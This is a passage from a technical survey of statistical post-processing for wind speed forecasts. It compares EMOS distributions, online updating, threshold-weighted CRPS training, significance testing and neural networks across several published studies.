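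new estimate = old estimate + γ · (latest error − old estimate)

Its expected squared error is about γv/2 + q/(2γ), which is lowest at γ = √(q/v), or 0.05 for the values used above. The minimum is 0.20, compared with 0.23 for the best sliding window. The improvement comes from giving the newest days the most weight. The estimate also doesn't jump when an old day drops out of the data. However, the CRPS differs by only about 0.4%.

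*Online Distributional Regression* (Hirsch, Berrisch and Ziel, 2024) presents an algorithm that updates the coefficients of a full distributional regression without going back to old data. For each parameter of the distribution, it stores weighted sums of the products of the predictors with each other and with the outcomes. When a new observation arrives, the algorithm multiplies the stored sums by 1 − γ, adds the new terms, and solves for the coefficients again. Its memory use stays constant however long it runs.

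This gives exactly the same answer as refitting on all the weighted data for ordinary regression, but only an approximation for distributional regression, because the weight of each past day depends on the scale estimated for that day. The algorithm cannot revise it later, when better estimates are available.

Hirsch and colleagues tested the forgetting factor on simulated data whose true coefficients jumped at random times, on average every 1,000 observations. The best value was 1/256, which corresponds to an effective sample of 256 observations. Stronger forgetting made the algorithm slower and less stable.

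They then forecast German electricity prices for each hour of the following day, using 1,631 days to start and 534 days to test. This required 12,816 fits per method. The alternative was to refit each model every day on all the data so far. These are two of the comparisons, both with a penalty that shrinks unimportant coefficients to zero:

| Distribution | CRPS, full refit | CRPS, updating | Time, full refit | Time, updating |
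|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, location and scale modelled | 2.898 | 2.898 | 95.7 minutes | 1.4 minutes |
| Student's t, all three parameters modelled | 2.863 | 2.893 | 207.8 minutes | 3.1 minutes |

Updating was about as accurate as a full refit and roughly 70 times as fast. But with a four-parameter distribution and no penalty, its CRPS was above 10,000, compared with 4.2 for the full refit.

Their advice on choosing γ applies to wind speed as well. The location and the scale can have different forgetting factors, and the one for the location should not be too high. If the location follows every recent error, the remaining errors look small and the forecaster underestimates the scale. Very short windows showed the same fault in 2005. They also warn that after one extreme observation it is unclear whether the scale, the skewness or the tails should change. The algorithm tends to make the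 largest change to whichever parameter it updates first.

Hirsch and colleagues fit by likelihood, but the CRPS allows an even simpler update. Moving the intercept of a normal forecast a small step down the slope of the latest score each day gives

new a = old a + η · (2 · PIT − 1)

where PIT is the latest PIT value and η is the step size. The intercept rises after an outcome above the forecast median and falls after one below it. Close to the optimum, this acts like a forgetting factor of η/(σ√π). With σ = 2 metres per second, a step of 0.18 corresponds to γ = 0.05.

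If the wind is 10 metres per second stronger than forecast, the earlier update, based on the latest error, raises the intercept by 0.5 metres per second, while the CRPS update can never move it by more than 0.18. But the CRPS update also responds slowly to real changes. After an upgrade that shifts the bias by 10 metres per second, it would need about two months to adjust, and a forecaster who knows the date of the upgrade would do better to restart the fit.

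## How good are the resulting forecasts of wind speed?

Fitted forecasts of wind speed are clearly better than the raw ensembles they start from, with a mean CRPS 8% to 18% lower in the studies that allow a direct comparison. Replacing the truncated normal distribution with another family rarely changed the score by more than about 1%. The fitted forecasts are weakest for strong winds, where fitting helps much less, and at lead times beyond about eleven days, where they are no longer clearly better than a forecast based on the station's recent climate.

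### Two hours ahead, without an ensemble

In the Stateline study of 2004, Gneiting and colleagues forecast the hourly average wind speed two hours ahead at Vansycle, a tower beside the Stateline wind farm on the border between Oregon and Washington. At such a short lead time, weather models gave less accurate forecasts than methods based on recent measurements, so the study used recent measurements from Vansycle and two other towers as predictors. One of these, Goodnoe Hills, is 146 kilometres to the west, and changes in the wind there tend to reach Vansycle two or three hours later.

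The predictive distribution was a censored normal. Its location was a linear function of the latest speeds at the towers, with separate coefficients for westerly and easterly winds at Goodnoe Hills. Its scale grew with the size of recent changes in wind speed. Gneiting and colleagues fitted the coefficients by minimising the CRPS over a sliding window of 45 days, and windows of 30 to 60 days worked about as well.

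Censoring and truncation give practically the same forecast at this site. The average speed was about 7 metres per second and the typical scale about 1.6, so a normal distribution puts less than 0.001% of its probability below zero.

The test ran from May to November 2003. The table averages the seven monthly results, in metres per second:

| Forecast | Uses the other towers | Mean absolute error | Mean CRPS | Mean width of 90% interval |
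|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | No | 1.61 | | |
| Autoregression, Vansycle only | No | 1.53 | 1.11 | 6.36 |
| Autoregression, three towers | Yes | 1.39 | | |
| Minimum CRPS fit | Yes | 1.34 | 0.97 | 5.31 |

Persistence assumes that the wind speed in two hours will equal the latest measurement. Autoregression predicts wind speed from its own recent values. The empty cells are for methods that forecast only a single number. The CRPS of such a forecast equals its absolute error, so the scores are comparable. The fitted distributions scored 40% better than persistence and had the lowest CRPS in every month, sometimes tied with a simpler version of the same model.

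Most of the improvement came from the extra measurements. Adding the other two towers to the autoregression closed about 70% of the gap in absolute error between the one-tower autoregression and the minimum CRPS fit. Letting the scale vary from hour to hour lowered the CRPS by less than 1%. The PIT histogram for the minimum CRPS fit was nearly flat, apart from a small excess at the upper end, so very strong winds occurred slightly more often than forecast. The histograms for the autoregressions had a hump, a sign that their forecasts were too wide.

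### One to two days ahead, from an ensemble

Thorarinsdottir and Gneiting applied their truncated normal model to 48-hour forecasts of maximum wind speed from the University of Washington's eight-member ensemble. They found the fitted forecasts calibrated and sharp, and substantially better than both the raw ensemble and climatology.

Baran and Lerch later compared the same model with log-normal and GEV models on three ensembles. They also built two switching models, which use the truncated normal when the ensemble median is below a threshold and a heavier-tailed distribution when it is above. For each ensemble, they chose the window length by comparing the mean CRPS of different lengths.

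| | Pacific Northwest | Germany | Hungary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 8 distinct members | 50 ECMWF members | 11 members |
| Lead time | 48 hours | 1 day | 42 hours |
| Wind speed | 12-hour maximum | Daily maximum | Instantaneous |
| Window | 30 days | 20 days | 43 days |
| Forecasts tested | 27,481 | 83,220 | 3,130 |
| **Mean CRPS (m/s)** | | | |
| Climatology | 1.412 | 1.550 | 1.046 |
| Raw ensemble | 1.353 | 1.263 | 0.803 |
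| Truncated normal | 1.114 | 1.045 | 0.738 |
| Log-normal | 1.114 | 1.037 | 0.741 |
| GEV | 1.100 | 1.034 | 0.737 |
| Truncated normal or log-normal | 1.105 | 1.033 | 0.737 |
| Truncated normal or GEV | 1.105 | 1.033 | 0.735 |

The truncated normal model lowered the CRPS of the raw ensemble by 18% in the Pacific Northwest, 17% in Germany and 8% in Hungary. The Hungarian ensemble needed less correction because its range already contained 68% of the observations, compared with the 83% expected of a calibrated ensemble. In the Pacific Northwest, the range contained 45% of the observations, compared with an expected 78%.

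The choice of distribution family mattered far less. The best alternative improved on the truncated normal by 1.3%, 1.1% and 0.4%. Even these small differences do not isolate the effect of the distribution's shape, because Baran and Lerch fitted the GEV by maximum likelihood and the other single families by minimising the CRPS. They also made the GEV's scale depend on the ensemble mean and the truncated normal's on the ensemble variance.

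Calibration improved greatly but remained imperfect. In Germany, the target coverage was 96%, the level expected of a calibrated 50-member ensemble. The raw ensemble range contained 45% of the observations, the truncated normal interval 92% and the GEV interval 95%. The truncated normal's histogram showed tails that were slightly too light. The GEV interval was wider, averaging 8.2 metres per second compared with 6.4 for the truncated normal. A formal test rejected uniform PIT values for every model in Germany and the Pacific Northwest. In Hungary it rejected the log-normal but not the truncated normal. Sample size probably partly explains the rejections, since with tens of thousands of cases such a test detects even tiny departures from uniformity.

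The forecaster has to find the threshold of a switching model by refitting the model for many candidate values. In *Combining predictive distributions for statistical post-processing of ensemble forecasts*, Baran and Lerch (2017) instead mix a truncated normal and a log-normal distribution and estimate the mixing weight together with the other coefficients. The mixture improves calibration significantly, but its CRPS has no closed formula, so fitting it takes much more computing.

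### A worldwide test in 2025

In the largest and most recent test, Kocsis and Baran fitted local truncated normal distributions to ECMWF's physics-based and machine-learning ensembles at 9,246 stations from September to November 2025. Their climatological forecast consisted of the 50 most recent observations.

Both raw ensembles had a worse mean CRPS than climatology, which looks odd for two of the world's leading forecasting systems. A forecast can contain a great deal of information and still lose, though, if it is biased and too narrow. Suppose the wind at a sheltered station varies with a standard deviation of 2 metres per second. The ensemble mean could predict it with an error of only 1.2, but the raw ensemble is 1.5 too high and has a spread of just 0.5. With normal distributions, the expected scores are:

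| Forecast | Expected CRPS (m/s) |
|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | 1.38 |
| Climatology | 1.13 |
| Ensemble with the bias removed | 0.76 |
| Ensemble with bias and spread corrected | 0.68 |

This ensemble accounts for 64% of the variance of the wind, but its raw forecast scores 22% worse than climatology. Fitting also reversed this ranking in the worldwide test, where the fitted forecasts were significantly better than climatology up to day 11 for both ensembles.

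The raw machine-learning ensemble scored about 4% worse than the physics-based one at every lead time. After fitting, the physics-based ensemble was significantly better only up to day 4 and at day 15. From day 5 to day 12 the machine-learning ensemble scored slightly better, but not significantly so. Most of the original gap must therefore have come from errors that can be corrected using a station's recent data. Kocsis and Baran suggest that the machine-learning model's coarser grid explains part of the gap.

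They also compared the truncated normal model with their quantile regression, which assumes no particular shape for the distribution. The truncated normal had the lower CRPS up to day 7, but the lead was significant only for the first three or four days. The result depended strongly on which part of the distribution they examined:

| Quantile | Better method at short lead times | Better method at long lead times |
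|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | Quantile regression | Quantile regression |
| 10th percentile | Quantile regression | Quantile regression |
| 25th percentile | Truncated normal | Quantile regression |
| 75th percentile | Truncated normal | Truncated normal |
| 90th percentile | Truncated normal | Quantile regression |
| 95th percentile | Truncated normal | Quantile regression |

At the 5th percentile, quantile regression was significantly better at all 15 lead times. At the 95th, it was significantly better after day 7, and its advantage grew with lead time. The rank histograms show that fitting the truncated normal removed most, but not all, of the underdispersion and bias. Quantile regression gave flatter histograms at each lead time shown.

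Two differences between the methods could explain the pattern. First, the truncated normal has a fixed shape, so its outer quantiles depend largely on the fit to ordinary winds. As the lead time grows, the best forecast also approaches the long-run distribution of the wind, which is more skewed. Second, the quantile regression pooled stations in clusters, so it had far more cases from which to estimate the tails. The comparison does not separate the two explanations.

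The test covered a single autumn. The short record also kept Kocsis and Baran from trying neural networks, which need more training data.

### When is a difference significant?

The mean CRPS over 9,246 stations and 79 days is an average of about 730,000 scores, but these are far from independent. One storm raises the scores of hundreds of stations at once, and a spell of unusual weather can last a week. Treating every score as independent would make almost any difference statistically significant.

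The usual remedy has two steps. The analyst averages the scores over all stations for each day, which leaves one number per day for each forecasting method. A test that allows for correlation between days then compares the two series. The most common is the Diebold–Mariano test, which Lakatos uses for German wind speeds. Its statistic is

t = √N · (mean score of F − mean score of G) / σ̂

where N is the number of days. If the two forecasts are equally good, t approximately follows a standard normal distribution in large samples. A clearly negative value favours F. The allowance for correlation is in σ̂², which estimates the variance of the daily score differences plus twice their covariances one day apart, two days apart, and so on.

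For example, suppose two methods differ by 0.010 metres per second on average over 79 days, and the daily differences have a standard deviation of 0.05. If the days are independent, t is 1.78, which is significant in a one-sided test at the 5% level. But if the correlation between daily differences is 0.5 for consecutive days and halves with each additional day of separation, σ̂² is three times as large and t drops to 1.03. The 79 days are then equivalent to only about 26 independent ones.

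Kocsis and Baran use a block bootstrap to estimate a 95% confidence interval for the skill score. They build 2,000 artificial test periods by randomly drawing blocks of consecutive days, of random length, from the real test period. Using blocks largely preserves the correlation between neighbouring days. They compute the skill score for each artificial period and derive the interval from the spread of the results.

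When a study tests forecasts at many lead times, some tests will show a difference by chance. The physics-based ensemble's advantage on four consecutive days is therefore better evidence than its isolated advantage at day 15. These tests cannot show whether results from one autumn also hold in winter.

### Strong winds

Many users care most about gales, but judging forecasts only on the days when gales occurred is misleading, as the simulation of the extremist forecaster showed, because even a perfect forecast looks too low on those days. For example, if the wind speed every day has a normal distribution with mean 8 and standard deviation 2 metres per second, the days above 12 metres per second average 12.75, which is 4.75 more than the mean of the correct forecast.

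The threshold-weighted CRPS avoids the problem. It uses all days but adds up the squared gaps only above a chosen wind speed r:

twCRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(t) − 1{t ≥ y})² dt, with t running from r upwards

It is proper because the choice of thresholds does not depend on the outcome. A false alarm costs something too, since a forecast that gives too much probability to winds above r has a larger gap on calm days. Baran and Lerch's German results show how much the choice of r matters:

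| Thresholds included | Raw ensemble | Truncated normal | Truncated normal or log-normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (ordinary CRPS) | 1.263 | 1.045 | 1.033 |
| Above 10 m/s | 0.211 | 0.200 | 0.191 |
| Above 12 m/s | 0.113 | 0.110 | 0.103 |
| Above 15 m/s | 0.043 | 0.042 | 0.039 |

The truncated normal model improved the ordinary CRPS by 17%, but improved the score for winds above 15 metres per second by only about 2%. The switching model, which uses the heavier-tailed log-normal on windy days, improved the strong-wind score by about 9%. The choice of distribution family therefore matters for strong winds, though it hardly affects the overall score.

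### Training on the threshold-weighted score

Wessel and colleagues changed the training loss but not the distribution family. They fitted truncated normal and truncated logistic models to the British data from their experiment with the improper weight, minimising the threshold-weighted CRPS above the 80th or 90th percentile of each station's wind speeds.

On the test data, the new fits improved the threshold-weighted score over ordinary minimum CRPS fits by about 0.8% for the 80th percentile and 1.3% for the 90th. They were also better calibrated at thresholds well above the one used in training. But when that threshold was the 90th percentile, the truncated normal model's ordinary CRPS worsened by 3.6%. Across clusters and distributions, larger gains for strong winds came with larger losses in the overall score.

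Suppose a truncated normal forecast has μ = 3 and σ = 2, and the threshold-weighted score uses a threshold of r = 6 metres per second. The forecast gives winds above 6 a probability of 7%. If the wind stays below 6, the score is 0.002, whether the wind was 1 or 5. If the wind reaches 9, the score is 2.88. When the wind stays below r, the loss depends only on the total forecast probability above r and how it is spread there, so it does not penalise the fit for misplacing the rest of the distribution. A truncated normal has only a location and a scale, and the fit uses both to match the upper tail.

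Wessel and colleagues found that a compromise works better than either extreme. They minimised

CRPS + γ · twCRPS

in which γ sets the extra weight on strong winds. With γ = 20, the truncated normal model kept nearly all of the gain for strong winds, while its ordinary CRPS rose by only 1.6%. Changing γ requires a new fit. Averaging the distributions from an ordinary fit and a threshold-weighted fit avoids that, because the forecaster can change the weights of the average at any time.

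The method needs much more data than a short sliding window provides. When Wessel and colleagues trained on random sets of stations, the gain became reliable only with enough stations, and higher thresholds required more stations. Training on single stations brought little benefit, even with 21 months of data. In a 40-day window at one station, wind speed exceeds its 90th percentile on only about four days, so the fitted shape of the tail would depend on a handful of observations.

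### Tuned weights

Hakvoort, François and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Statistical Postprocessing for Extreme Wind Speeds using Tuned Weighted Scoring Rules*, replaced the sudden start at r with a smooth weight inside the integral:

w(t) = c + Φ((t − m)/s)

The weight rises gradually around the speed m, and the constant c keeps some weight on light winds. A search algorithm tried about 200 combinations of settings to find the best compromises between the ordinary CRPS and the threshold-weighted CRPS above 12 metres per second.

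Hakvoort and colleagues used winter forecasts 48 hours ahead from a single run of the Dutch weather service's regional model, with observations from stations across the Netherlands. They fitted linear models, which resemble EMOS, and convolutional neural networks, which can use the pattern of forecast winds on the grid around a station. To make the networks' forecasts more stable, they trained ten copies and averaged their predicted distributions.

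For the linear models, tuning reduced the trade-off but did not remove it. Training only on thresholds above 12 metres per second improved the Brier score for winds above 15 metres per second by up to about 20%, but made it up to about 50% worse at lower thresholds. The smooth weights gave smaller gains and losses. With the tuned weight, the networks did not do significantly worse than before up to 12 metres per second, and they did better above that.

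The tuned weights themselves explain part of this contrast:

| Weight function | Weight at 5 m/s | Weight at 12 m/s | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steep, chosen for linear models | 0.02 | 1.02 | 50 |
| Gentle, chosen for linear models | 0.26 | 1.04 | 4 |
| Chosen for networks | 1.40 | 1.72 | 1.2 |

The weight used to train the networks is almost flat, so the training differs little from ordinary minimum CRPS estimation. When Hakvoort and colleagues used the same weight for a linear model, the Brier skill rose by at most about 0.02. The networks' result therefore shows that a mild emphasis on strong winds can avoid the trade-off, but not that a stronger emphasis would. Above 17 metres per second, the linear model trained only on high thresholds had the best scores. However, only about 1% of the training observations exceeded 15.4 metres per second, and the uncertainty above 15 was very large.

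With these tuned losses, the choice between truncated normal, log-normal, GEV and mixtures of them made no significant difference, whereas in the German results above the heavier-tailed distributions helped with strong winds. The Dutch study used one model run instead of an ensemble, so its distributions were based on less information about which days were uncertain.

### Neural networks

A neural network can replace the two linear equations for μ and σ. It maps the predictors to the location and scale of a truncated normal distribution and is trained by minimising the same closed-form CRPS. It can represent curved relationships and use dozens of predictors, but it has many more coefficients to estimate.

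Neural networks improve only slightly on EMOS when there is little data and few predictors. Baran and Baran trained a network with one hidden layer of 25 units on 51-day windows for their three Hungarian wind farms. Its CRPS was 11.1% lower than that of the raw ensemble, compared with reductions of 10.3% for a truncated normal EMOS model, 9.5% for a log-normal one and 9.1% for a truncated GEV. To get enough training cases, they pooled data from the three farms and all lead times within each forecast day, whereas EMOS had separate coefficients for each farm and lead time.

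A network can also do much worse than a local fit. Lakatos compared the two on 48-hour ECMWF forecasts for German stations in 2016, giving both only the mean and standard deviation of the ensemble. A truncated normal model fitted separately to each station on 60 days of data had a 27% lower CRPS than a network trained on about nine years of data from all stations. Because the inputs did not identify the station, the network could not adjust for local conditions, such as whether a station was on a ridge or in a valley. A regional EMOS model, which has the same limitation, scored about 1% worse than the network.

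The results changed when Lakatos gave the methods 46 predictors, including other weather variables, the altitude and position of each station, and the time of year. The EMOS models then used boosting, which adds the most useful predictors step by step. At stations with training data, the best method was a transformer, a network that weighs information from all stations to forecast for one. Its CRPS was 4.9% lower than the basic network's. The local boosted EMOS model stayed competitive. Its mean absolute error was 2.0% lower than the basic network's, while the transformer's was 4.5% lower.

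At places without observations, the local EMOS models were far worse than the networks. With the large set of predictors, EMOS models fitted to clusters of similar stations did better there than every other model, including the networks.

Neural networks have a clearer advantage for wind gusts. *Comparison of Model Output Statistics and Neural Networks to Postprocess Wind Gusts* (Primo, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) used the German weather service's 20-member regional ensemble, with forecasts 3 to 21 hours ahead for 170 stations. Its EMOS model had a truncated logistic distribution and local coefficients. The study scored 2020 forecasts of the probability that the strongest gust in an hour would exceed 25 knots (12.9 metres per second).

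Every fitted method improved on the raw ensemble. The networks had the best Brier scores except in the first few hours, when the weather service's own regression method scored best because it also used the latest observations. Once Primo and colleagues gave a network those observations, it was slightly ahead in those hours too. The networks beat EMOS mainly because they better distinguished windy hours from calm ones, which recalibrating the EMOS forecasts could not have achieved. The ranking stayed mostly the same at higher thresholds, although there were few such gusts to judge by. Primo and colleagues report that *Machine learning methods for postprocessing ensemble forecasts of wind gusts* (2021), an earlier comparison on data from the same forecasting system, also found networks ahead of established methods.

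The comparison was uneven because the networks could use many more weather variables and much more data than EMOS. Each EMOS fit used about 585 training days, all from after the last upgrade of the weather model, because a longer record that mixed model versions had given worse results. Each network used about 564,000 cases from all stations since 2010, with extra inputs that marked the model version. Fitting and forecasting for all stations and lead times took about three minutes with EMOS and 42 hours with a standard network, although this comparison is rough because the hardware differed.
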